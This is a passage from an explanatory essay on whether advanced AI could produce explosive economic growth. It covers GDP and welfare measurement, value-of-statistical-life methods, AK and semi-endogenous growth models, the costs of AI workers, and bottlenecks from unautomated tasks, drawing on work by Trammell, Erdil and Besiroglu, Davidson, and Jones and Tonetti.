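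Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since their populations stopped growing quickly. He argues that growth mostly meant supporting more people before then, and has meant new kinds of goods since. He cites historical evidence that several major groups of goods each rose and then fell as a share of total spending. This evidence supports the mechanism, but does not show that it would keep growth constant after full automation.

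### The case for growth many orders of magnitude faster

Trammell also takes seriously the argument that AI could raise GDP growth enormously. If machines can make everything, including more machines, and preferences are homothetic, output grows at the rate the machines multiply times the share of output used to make them (derived in the section on growth theory). As evidence that machines could multiply very quickly, he notes that an octopus can have about 250,000 offspring in a year. He considers this a loose lower bound on what is feasible, because an octopus egg must build a whole animal by itself, while an automated economy could divide the work among many specialized factories.

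His second argument is that if machines can do whatever people do, but 100 times as fast, they could get through a thousand years of ordinary economic history in ten. He sees two gaps in this argument. Some research may have to proceed one step at a time, and machines might change the direction of history as well as its pace, for instance by inventing many more new goods.

From these considerations he arrives at rough probabilities for the peak growth rate of real GDP:

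- If people automate everything, his central case is growth six or seven orders of magnitude above today's. Starting from 3 percent a year, six orders of magnitude would be 3 million percent.
- His interquartile range, still assuming full automation, runs from one order of magnitude above today's rate to twelve. He leaves room for growth slower than today's.
- He gives a chance of about 1 in 3 that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen by more than a factor of ten.

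Combining the last two gives 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2, so his median is a peak growth rate ten times today's. If today's rate is 3 percent a year, that peak is 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

These numbers are personal judgments, and Trammell describes himself as better at generating insights than at weighing them. The figure of six or seven orders of magnitude is an extrapolation from animal reproduction to a whole economy. He also says he has no idea how people would divide their spending after even 25 years of growth at 30 percent. He counts a growth rate as a peak only if it lasts long enough for output to grow at least tenfold. That takes almost nine years at 30 percent a year, but it could take well under a year at the rates in the upper half of his range.

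The forecast also has no date, so it could never be proved wrong. He says slow adoption and regulation could delay the acceleration by two or three decades. When Epoch AI asked him about the next five decades, he thought growth ten times today's was more likely than not, and gave about even odds of growth far beyond that.

### How large the bias has been

In *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, Samuelson and Swamy (1974) proved several results about price and quantity indices under homothetic preferences, including independence from the path taken, but warned readers not to rely on the "Santa Claus hypothesis" that tastes are homothetic. Hillinger (2002) quotes this warning in *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement*, but thinks chained indices are still useful as partial indicators of welfare, provided nobody treats them as complete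 measures of it.

Two more recent papers estimate how much US growth statistics differ from growth in welfare. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2021) starts from the growth of spending on healthcare relative to manufactured goods. A chained index weights the price changes of the 1950s by what people bought in the 1950s. But if Americans have moved towards healthcare because they are older and richer, then measuring how much better off they are today requires weighting price changes over the whole period by what people want today. The chained index gives too little weight to healthcare in the early decades, and so understates how much the slow improvement of such industries mattered.

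US total factor productivity rose 60 percent between 1947 and 2014, and would have risen 78 percent if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1947. Baqaee and Burstein calculate that welfare-relevant productivity rose only 47 percent if rising incomes and changing tastes caused the whole shift in that mix. The gap between 60 and 47 percent is about 0.13 percentage points a year. It would be smaller if changes in relative prices caused part of the shift, and would disappear if they caused all of it.

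Jaravel and Lashkari (2023), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, define a household's real consumption as the amount it would have to spend, at the prices of one chosen year, to be as well off as it actually is. Calculating this directly would require knowing people's preferences in full. Oulton, in *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity*, explains that these preferences are impossible to estimate in practice because official price indices have hundreds of components, so there would be more parameters than observations. Jaravel and Lashkari instead compare households with different incomes in the same year to find how the cost of living changes as people become richer.

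Between 1955 and 2019, cumulative inflation was 700 percent for American households at the top of the income distribution and 875 percent for those at the bottom. Americans had lower incomes in the past and spent a larger share of their budgets on necessities, which were relatively cheap at the time. Jaravel and Lashkari find that the conventional method therefore understates average real consumption in 1955, measured at 2019 prices, by 11.5 percent. Correcting for this lowers growth over the period from 2.07 to 1.89 percent a year.

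At 1955 prices, the correction would instead raise growth. They explain this with burgers and mobile phones. As people became richer, they wanted to spend more on phones, just as phones were becoming relatively cheap. The conventional method therefore understates the gain when it is measured at the old prices and overstates it when it is measured at today's. When preferences depend on income, even a correct growth rate depends on which year's prices are used.

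Both corrections are below 0.2 percentage points a year, far too small to matter to a dispute over whether growth will be 2 or 10 percent. This suggests that GDP has been a tolerable guide to long-run consumption growth. It is weaker evidence about a future with advanced AI, because Jaravel and Lashkari's analysis shows that the correction grows with the gap between luxury and necessity inflation and with the distance from the chosen year. Very fast growth that made some goods almost free could change both people's tastes and relative prices more than past growth did.

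The historical estimates also cover only the path the United States took. Trammell's claim is about how that path compares with hypothetical paths on which people invented more or fewer goods, and no national statistics exist for those.

The problem can also appear over short periods, when tastes change suddenly. Baqaee and Burstein find that standard indices for everyday consumer goods understated welfare-relevant inflation by about 0.5 percent between 2018 and 2019 and by 4 percent between 2004 and 2019. In the Covid-19 recession, spending moved towards certain sectors as their prices were rising faster, and measured real consumption depended on the order in which supply and demand changed.

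### Other measures of prosperity

Trammell rejects a return to valuing output at a fixed year's prices, because this would give too much weight to goods that have since become cheap. He does not think any single number can replace GDP, and he recommends different measures for different purposes.

He suggests using energy consumption to track how quickly civilization is using up the resources available to it. This avoids price indices, since a joule is the same in any year. But it is a poor measure of well-being, because neither a cure for a disease nor a computer chip that did twice the work on the same electricity would change energy consumption.

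He tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world will feel like it is changing, if people's spending on a good is a fair proxy for the attention they give it. Path-dependence is less of an objection to this use, because how abrupt a change feels can also depend on what came before.

He favours the measure of well-being he developed with Charles Jones, which uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. In an example from James Pethokoukis's *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, workers need an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that causes one more death per 10,000 workers, which implies a VSL of $10 million.

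Trammell and Jones show that the VSL equals the utility a person expects from the rest of life, divided by the utility of one more dollar. A rise in the VSL can therefore mean that life has become better or that a dollar has become less useful. They use interest rates to tell the two apart. People save until a dollar spent today is worth as much to them as that dollar plus interest spent later. A high interest rate implies that they expect a dollar to lose usefulness quickly. Putting these together gives

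growth of lifetime utility = growth of the VSL + *ρ* − *i*

where *i* is the risk-free interest rate and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount future utility. Both the VSL and the interest rate can be in current dollars, so the method needs no deflator and no list of goods. If AI produced a new medicine or a new form of entertainment, its value would in principle appear in what people will pay to go on living.

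For the United States between 1940 and 2024, the main calculation uses VSL growth of 6.0 percent a year, an average interest rate of 4.7 percent, and an assumed discount rate of 1 percent. This implies that lifetime utility grew 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total. Estimating the VSL from incomes instead gives about fivefold growth. Trammell and Jones compare these results with the conventional method, which applies a fixed utility function with diminishing returns to consumption growth and gives only about a doubling. They think new and better goods may explain the gap by raising the limit on how good life can be.

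The result is very sensitive to the choice of interest rate. Raising the rate by one percentage point lowers growth in lifetime utility by one point a year, which divides the total gain over 84 years by about 2.3. The baseline uses the short-term Treasury bill rate plus one point. Trammell and Jones find that if the right rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

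The timing of the gain is also odd, because all of it comes before 1980. Lifetime utility grows by 10.1 percent a year in the 1940s and 7.4 percent in the 1960s, and by 1980 it is almost nine times its 1940 level. It then falls by 0.5 percent a year, which would leave Americans about a fifth worse off in 2024 than in 1980. The most likely cause is the data, because the series joins estimates from census wages up to 1980 to a Department of Transportation figure for 2024. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* had warned that different methods give such different values that extending the series this way might reveal little.

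In the same post, Trammell considers other explanations for a rising VSL. People may have become more afraid of death because fewer of them believe in heaven, or they may have changed their beliefs about the danger of jobs such as coal mining. Or the value of a dollar may have fallen faster than savers expected, in which case interest rates give the wrong correction. He thinks the gap is too large for any one explanation and gives each some weight.

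At present, the measure could not be used to distinguish a 2 percent rise in well-being from AI in a given year from a 10 percent rise. A rising VSL would not be a reliable sign by itself either. As Trammell notes, new goods could increase the value of an extra dollar by more than they increase the value of life, so the VSL would fall even as people became better off.

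## Growth theory: machines that replace workers and researchers

Real GDP grows when an economy uses more labour, uses more capital, or gets more out of both. Economists often relate the three with a production function such as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is total factor productivity (TFP). The exponent *a* is capital's share of income. If it is 0.4, a 1 percent increase in capital raises output by 0.4 percent, and a 1 percent increase in labour raises it by 0.6 percent. In growth rates,

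growth of *Y* = growth of *A* + *a* × growth of *K* + (1 − *a*) × growth of *L*

### What 15 percent growth would take today

Suppose the labour force stays flat and capital grows as fast as output. With a capital share of 0.4, output growth of 15 percent a year then consists of 6 percentage points from capital and 9 from TFP. Growth of 10 percent would need TFP growth of 6 percent a year, and growth of 30 percent would need 18 percent. US TFP grew 0.8 percent in 2025.

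Automation could make this easier by raising capital's share. When machines take over tasks from people, adding machines raises output by more, and the fixed number of people limits output less.

| Capital share | TFP growth needed for 15% output growth | Output growth if TFP grows 0.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 8.0% |

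If the capital share rose to 0.9, ordinary TFP growth would support output growth of 8 percent a year, provided that firms invested enough to keep capital growing at the same rate. The Baumol effect might keep the capital share from rising that far.

### Machines that do every task

In today's economy, capital has diminishing returns. When the capital share is 0.4, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 32 percent. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. People become more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones.

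Under full automation, a new machine can come with a machine to operate it. Doubling all the machines therefore doubles output, and the production function becomes

*Y* = *AK*

where *A* is now the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Economists call this the AK model. If people invest a fraction *s* of output and a fraction *δ* of capital wears out each year, capital grows by *sAK* − *δK*. Dividing by *K* gives

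growth = *sA* − *δ*

Here *A* is also the rate at which the number of machines would grow if the economy only built more machines. The economy's growth rate is *A* times the share of output used to build them, minus the depreciation rate.

Full automation alone does not make this growth fast. If capital is worth three years of output, *A* is one third. If investment is 21 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth is 21 ÷ 3 − 5 = 2 percent a year. But this growth can continue without better technology or more people. Before automation, growth without either would eventually stop, because the same rate of investment would only replace worn-out machines.

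Better technology has a larger effect because it raises *A*, which raises the growth rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that steady TFP growth in a fully automated economy makes output growth rise without limit, although output stays finite at every date. In the example above, TFP growth of 2 percent a year would raise output growth to 4 percent at once, but growth would then take about 47 years to reach 15 percent and nearly 80 to reach 30. Double-digit growth within a decade or two would need either much faster technological progress or far more productive capital from the start.

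### How much an economy would have to invest

The same equation gives the investment that any growth rate requires. Let *v* be the capital-output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by a year's GDP. If capital is to grow at rate *g*, firms must add *gK* to the stock and also replace the *δK* that wears out. As a share of GDP,

investment = *v* × (*g* + *δ*)

The table uses depreciation of 5 percent a year.

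| Growth per year | *v* = 3 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 1 | *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 14% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 15% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 105% | 70% | 35% | 17.5% |

With a capital-output ratio of 3, growth of 30 percent would require investing more than the whole of GDP. One country might import some of the capital, but the world as a whole could not. Growth of 15 percent is possible in theory, but an economy that invests 21 percent of GDP would have to raise that to 60 percent. Consumption would fall from 79 to 40 percent of GDP and take about five years to regain its old level.

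A short boom could avoid much of this investment by getting more output from the existing capital. If output grew 15 percent a year for five years while capital grew only 5 percent a year, the capital-output ratio would fall from 3 to 1.9. But TFP would have to grow by about 13 percent a year instead of 9. The investment requirement therefore matters most for forecasts of sustained growth, because the ratio can keep falling only if capital keeps becoming more productive.

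### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at 30 percent growth with an ordinary rate of investment. This is one of their three arguments for explosive growth, and it needs no technological progress after AI can replace workers. Labour and capital have exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 in their production function, and firms can buy an AI system that does one person's work for *c* dollars. If firms divide investment between AI workers and other capital so as to maximize long-run growth, and if depreciation is negligible, then

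growth ≈ 1,262 × *s* / *c*^0.7

They estimate *c* from the price of chips in 2023 and a best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. This gives a cost of $15,000 per AI worker, at which investing 20 percent of output produces growth of 30 percent a year. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second instead, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6 percent. By their figures, the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years, so a tenfold underestimate of the brain's operations would delay the result by a little over eight years.

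The $15,000 pays for computing hardware and electricity but not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu put a state-of-the-art industrial robot at around $100,000, though they think mass production could make robots much cheaper. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, growth would be about 7 percent. They also calculate that if capital lost 30 percent of its value each year, the economy would need to invest 40 percent of output, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

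A more serious weakness is that the AI workers use very little other capital. The paper's figures for the US capital stock and employment in 2019 imply about $390,000 of capital per worker. At the mix that maximizes growth, each AI worker would have only about $6,400 of capital besides itself, yet would produce more than a quarter as much as an American worker. The total capital-output ratio would fall to about two thirds, which is why 20 percent investment is enough. If each AI worker instead needed $390,000 of other capital to produce as much as an American worker does now, growth would be about 5.5 percent before depreciation. Some of today's capital is homes and offices that AI workers would not need, so the right amount of capital per AI worker is probably in between. The prediction of explosive growth depends on this amount at least as much as on the price of chips.

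Delays in investment also slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu model them by making actual investment a moving average of past spending, and describe the effect as minor. In their equations, an average lag of one year would lower growth from 30 to 24 percent a year, and a lag of two years to 21 percent, rates that are still in double digits but no longer explosive.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that a larger workforce might not make anyone richer. Doubling the population roughly doubles output but leaves output per person the same. If AI workers do not consume, explosive growth requires human consumption per person to rise explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this could happen for some time without new technology, because raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply its GDP by orders of magnitude. They accept that explosive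 growth would be significantly harder if AI could not speed up research.

### Research that pays for more research

AI could also replace the people who produce new technology. Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

growth of *A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*φ*)

- *A* is TFP, which stands here for the stock of useful ideas.
- *R* is the amount of research, whether people or machines do it, and *θ* is a constant that sets the pace.
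- *λ* measures how much faster progress becomes with more research at the same time. It is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out, a second copy of the same blueprint is worth no more than one.
- *φ* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Models with this equation are called semi-endogenous, because researchers produce the growth but the number of researchers depends on population, which the model does not explain. For TFP to grow at a constant rate, research has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. This requires *λ* × growth of *R* to equal *φ* × growth of *A*, so

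growth of *A* = *r* × growth of *R*, where *r* = *λ*/*φ*

Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of *r* = 0.32 for the US economy from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling the amount of research eventually raises TFP by about 25 percent.

Now suppose machines can do research, so a richer economy can buy more of it. Let *d* be the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that output can buy, including AI workers, rise by 1 percent. If these inputs and research both grow by 1 percent a year, output grows by *d* percent from the inputs and *r* percent from the new ideas. If *r* + *d* is greater than one, output grows faster than the inputs. The extra output pays for still faster growth in inputs, so growth accelerates. If the sum is less than one, each round of growth is weaker than the one before.

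With *r* at 0.32, the condition holds if *d* is above 0.68. Today *d* is about 0.4, since an economy cannot use its output to make more people. Full automation would raise *d* to about 1 and *r* + *d* to about 1.32. This is Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument for explosive growth. It already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so that fact alone does not refute it.

Aghion, Jones and Jones derive a more general condition that covers partial automation. In the notation above, if machines do a fraction *a* of production tasks and a fraction *b* of research tasks, growth explodes when *a* + *br* exceeds one. This assumes that a 1 percent improvement in ideas raises output by 1 percent. The table uses *r* = 0.32 in this condition.

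| Production tasks done by machines | Research tasks done by machines | *a* + *br* | Does growth explode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.53 | No |
| 40% | 100% | 0.72 | No |
| 70% | 70% | 0.92 | No |
| 80% | 80% | 1.06 | Yes |
| 90% | 40% | 1.03 | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 1.32 | Yes |

When growth explodes in this model, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Charles Jones, 2026) presents a shorter proof by OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. This proof rewrites capital and ideas in units that remove their diminishing returns, then shows that the feedback grows more than proportionally with the stock of ideas. The condition is the same with depreciation, because the feedback eventually outgrows it.

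The condition assumes that machines and people combine so that no single task can block output. Aghion, Jones and Jones find that if tasks are strong complements, machines have to replace people in all of them.

In the table, automating research alone is not enough, even if machines take it over completely. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which automated research makes output infinite while people still produce all the goods, but it requires *r* to be greater than one, which is about three times the estimate for the US economy. They acknowledge this limit, writing that AI might cope better than people with the growing amount a researcher has to know, but "would not change what is in the pond" if good ideas are running out. The table therefore supports the thesis of Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

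An *r* above one is more plausible in a single field. If AI systems do AI research, better software makes each of them a better researcher, so *R* rises in proportion to *A* even on the same chips. The equation then becomes growth of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(*λ* − *φ*), and progress accelerates on its own if *λ* is greater than *φ*. Aghion, Jones and Jones work through a similar case of AI that improves its own intelligence. They conclude that the direct effect on output might be modest unless the AI can also find ways to improve the physical tasks that production depends on.

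Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these kinds of feedback. In their model, progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if neither could alone. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if machines do all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors.

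*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column by the same four economists, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13 percent of tasks and notes that automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. With the single research equation above, the threshold is 76 percent if machines do the same share of tasks in production and research. Feedback between sectors partly explains the gap. The column acknowledges that its 13 percent threshold assumes there are no bottlenecks. In the paper, bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. A forecast based on this model therefore depends on how fast automation will advance as well as how many tasks AI can do today.

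### How fast growth would accelerate

A model can meet the condition for explosive growth and still take a very long time to reach 10 percent. Take the fully automated economy, with *r* at 0.32, *λ* at one and *φ* at about 3.1. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate eventually settles onto the path

growth = 4.1 / (years left until output becomes infinite)

Growth therefore reaches 10 percent about 41 years before the infinite date and 30 percent about 14 years before it. The rise from 2 to 10 percent takes about 165 years, and the rise from 10 to 30 percent takes 27. If *λ* is one half and *r* is unchanged, the second rise takes 34 years. Research feedback of this strength can matter in the next few decades only if something else first raises growth to near 10 percent. Cheap AI workers could do that, as could a field such as AI software if its own feedback is much stronger.

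Nobody expects output to become infinite. Davidson argues that this is no reason to dismiss the models that predict it, because every model applies only within a certain range, and one that fails near a physical limit can still be informative before then.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a more specific objection to the models. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, which is the time each trip around the feedback loop takes, rapidly shrinks towards zero. If AI systems needed a new chip factory for each round, and a factory always took at least a year to build, the generation time could not fall below a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity.

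### Surges that do not last

Aghion, Jones and Jones show that a one-time increase in the share of automated research tasks raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, if ideas are getting harder to find and the remaining tasks still need people. Growth stays higher only if automation keeps advancing. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and their effective number grows exponentially.

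A level effect could still be very large. Suppose TFP had been growing by 1 percent a year, and AI multiplied the amount of research by 100 and then held it there. With *r* at 0.32, TFP would eventually be about 4.4 times as high as otherwise, and output would be almost 12 times as high once capital had adjusted. The speed would depend on how well researchers can work in parallel. If *λ* is one, TFP would double in two and a half years. If *λ* is one half, doubling would take twelve and a half years. TFP would then grow by an average of 5.7 percent a year, just short of what 10 percent output growth requires.

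Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument for explosive growth also relies on level effects. If AI made 90 percent of tasks almost free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, people could move into the other 10 percent and output would rise a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30 percent a year if this rise took less than about 17 years, and more than 10 percent if it took less than 48. A level effect this large could therefore last long enough to meet a ten-year test for sustained growth.

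Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments, because the hundredfold figure assumes unlimited AI labour. They estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. If AI added to each task only nine times as much labour as people already supplied, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

### Davidson's argument from history

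Davidson thinks this kind of feedback drove growth for most of history. More ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth accelerated for thousands of years. Then, from about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. This broke the loop, and growth at the frontier stopped accelerating. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, with AI systems taking the place of people.

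Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model of this loop to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE. Its median prediction for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson does not accept this as a forecast, because the model assumes that more output still leads to more people. He would trust it only if AI could replace human workers.

The historical evidence for the loop is mixed. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. This fits the theory, although two rankings of five regions would match by chance one time in 120. But growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution more abruptly than Roodman's model can easily explain. Most papers on very long-run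 growth describe a single transition at that time rather than a steady acceleration, and the ancient data are too poor to settle the question.

Models of modern growth also give explosive growth once machines can replace workers, so the argument does not depend entirely on ancient history. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that the growth effects of fully automating production are robust across the models they review. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that semi-endogenous models correctly explain recent growth. These models imply that growth will slow this century if AI does not replace workers, because the population, and with it the number of researchers, will grow more slowly.

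Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reviewed Davidson's report. Erdil and Besiroglu cite his review as a source of the objection that regulation could curtail AI's effects on growth. Davidson treats regulation as one of many possible bottlenecks, along with slow physical experiments, extracting materials, and the time people need to adjust. He replies that none of these is certain to apply, that the incentives to remove them would be huge, and that a single country willing to remove them would be enough. The last point is weaker for GWP growth than for national growth, because that country would first have to become a large part of the world economy.

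Davidson sees a less than 50 percent chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, but says he has spent very little time on the question. Overall, he gives a probability of more than one third that AI would lead to explosive growth if it could do any worker's job more cheaply. He did not expect AI to reach that point soon. In 2021 he thought explosive growth was unlikely in the next 20 years, because no part of the economy showed signs of rapid acceleration.

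### Nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine reasons why AI that can replace workers might not lead to explosive growth. They use "unlikely" for a probability of 10 to 33 percent and "very unlikely" for 1 to 10 percent.

| Possible obstacle | Will it block explosive growth? | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | The gains would be huge, and falling training costs would make limits hard to enforce |
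| Scarce land, energy or capital | Unlikely | There is room to expand by orders of magnitude |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Even a slow transition would probably take no more than 30 to 40 years |
| Unreliable or misaligned AI | Unlikely | It would have to keep a large share of tasks in human hands |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | A growing AI workforce could be enough without new ideas |
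| Growth missing from the statistics | Unlikely | Past revisions to GDP show little systematic bias |
| Preference for human-made goods | Very unlikely | It would have to cover an implausibly large share of spending |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | None of them let an economy produce its own labour |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | The economy is still far from them |

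There is little evidence on regulation. The main historical case is Britain's attempt to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country between the 1780s and 1840s, which failed because people smuggled both out. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from foreigners while using it freely at home, so its failure is poor evidence on whether governments could restrict AI in their own hospitals and courts.

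Slow automation could prevent explosive growth and still leave growth in double digits. If output rose a hundredfold over 40 years at a steady rate, it would grow about 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that growth would be this steady, because automating the last few tasks would remove the remaining bottlenecks and bring most of the gain at the end.

If the nine obstacles were independent, these verdicts would imply a 9 to 57 percent chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", given AI that can do most or all tasks, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. Their range is higher because they think the obstacles are correlated. For instance, if AI is very good at solving problems, it will find ways around several of them at once. They consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably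 low, but caution against high confidence in explosive growth because predicting it requires applying the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

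## Growth theory: unautomated tasks, scarce inputs and demand

Models that predict explosive growth usually assume either that machines can do every task or that no single task can limit total output. Many economists who expect slower growth disagree, arguing that people will keep doing some tasks for a long time and that these tasks will limit the gains from doing everything else extremely well.

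### The limit that unautomated tasks set

Suppose an economy produces its output from many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution *σ* below one between them. Let *u* be the share of today's costs that goes to tasks machines cannot do, and let machines multiply the output of every other task by *m*. If the output of the remaining tasks stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

(*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*^(−(1 − *σ*)/*σ*))^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

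When *σ* is 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)/*m*). If people keep 20 percent of tasks by cost, a tenfold rise in everything else multiplies total output by 3.6, and a hundredfold rise multiplies it by 4.8. Even an unlimited supply of everything else only multiplies it by 5. In general,

limit = (1/*u*)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Unautomated tasks can put a ceiling on output and still allow a decade of double-digit growth. If the ceiling is five times current output and the economy reaches it in ten years, output grows by an average of 17.5 percent a year. Growth then stops unless people get better at their remaining tasks or machines take over more of them.

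The formula leaves out the workers whose tasks are automated. If they all move into the remaining tasks and are equally productive there, the output of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/*u*, and so does the limit. The table shows the limit with and without this reallocation, as a multiple of initial output.

| Cost share machines cannot do | *σ* = 0.3, workers stay | *σ* = 0.3, workers move | *σ* = 0.5, workers stay | *σ* = 0.5, workers move | *σ* = 0.7, workers stay | *σ* = 0.7, workers move |
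|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 43 | 214 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 | 215 | 2,154 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 | 1,086 | 21,715 |

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a hundredfold gain from 90 percent automation, assuming that *σ* = 0.5 and that workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If those workers retire on their new wealth or cannot retrain, the gain is only tenfold.

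Growth of 10 percent a year for ten years multiplies output by 2.6. If workers do not move to other tasks, this requires machines to supply unlimited amounts of tasks that make up 34 percent of costs when the elasticity *σ* is 0.7, 61 percent when it is 0.5, and 89 percent when it is 0.3. People who agree about what AI will be able to do could still disagree about double-digit growth because they assume different elasticities.

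### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to US history and then simulate the future. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones hold back total output. In their model, either labour or capital can do a task, and firms switch to capital when it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because performance of the task now improves as fast as machines do instead of as fast as people do.

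They estimate that in the US private business sector since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no tasks after 1950, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower.

These estimates need a figure for the share of tasks that firms have automated, which no statistical agency publishes. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimated gap also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti (2026) reported a gap of at least 5 points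 across sectors in January, using a slightly different definition, and at least 3 in March.

For the future, they let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. They run the model at two speeds:

- **Machines improve as they have in private business.** Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth.
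- **Machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

They consider these two extremes and expect something in between. US growth in 2026 is far from the simulated path in the faster run, so the dates in that run are best read as years since the break with the past. Growth there takes about 20 years to approach double digits.

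At each speed of automation, Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually do all tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slower run, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years. A forecast for the 2030s therefore depends much more on the pace of automation than on whether the last few tasks are ever automated.

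The elasticity also matters a great deal over longer periods. Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback with a number Φ, roughly

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at their tasks + automation rate / (1 − *σ*)) / growth of output

The automation rate is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above one. In the private business run, people's productivity grows 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and output grows 3 percent. The paper's value for *σ* is 0.3, which puts Φ just below one. Raising *σ* alone to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, and by the paper's approximation income would become infinite in about 170 years. With *σ* at 0.7, this would take less than 50 years. With *σ* at 0.1, growth would never explode and would settle at about 4 percent a year.

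Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. The journal version, presented in Chinese by 冷眸 (2026) in *AI与我们的经济未来*, says annual growth could exceed 5 percent if AI eventually automates almost all weak links. It also discloses that Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, and that the company approached him after he had finished the article.

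### How well economists know the elasticity

One of Jones and Tonetti's two reasons for choosing 0.3 is the large literature on how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A meta-analysis they cite argues for an average of 0.3, while one recent paper finds 0.4 to 0.5 and another finds 0.5 to 0.7. In their model, these estimates are upper bounds on *σ*, because firms can substitute capital for labour by automating more tasks as well as by changing the mix of tasks.

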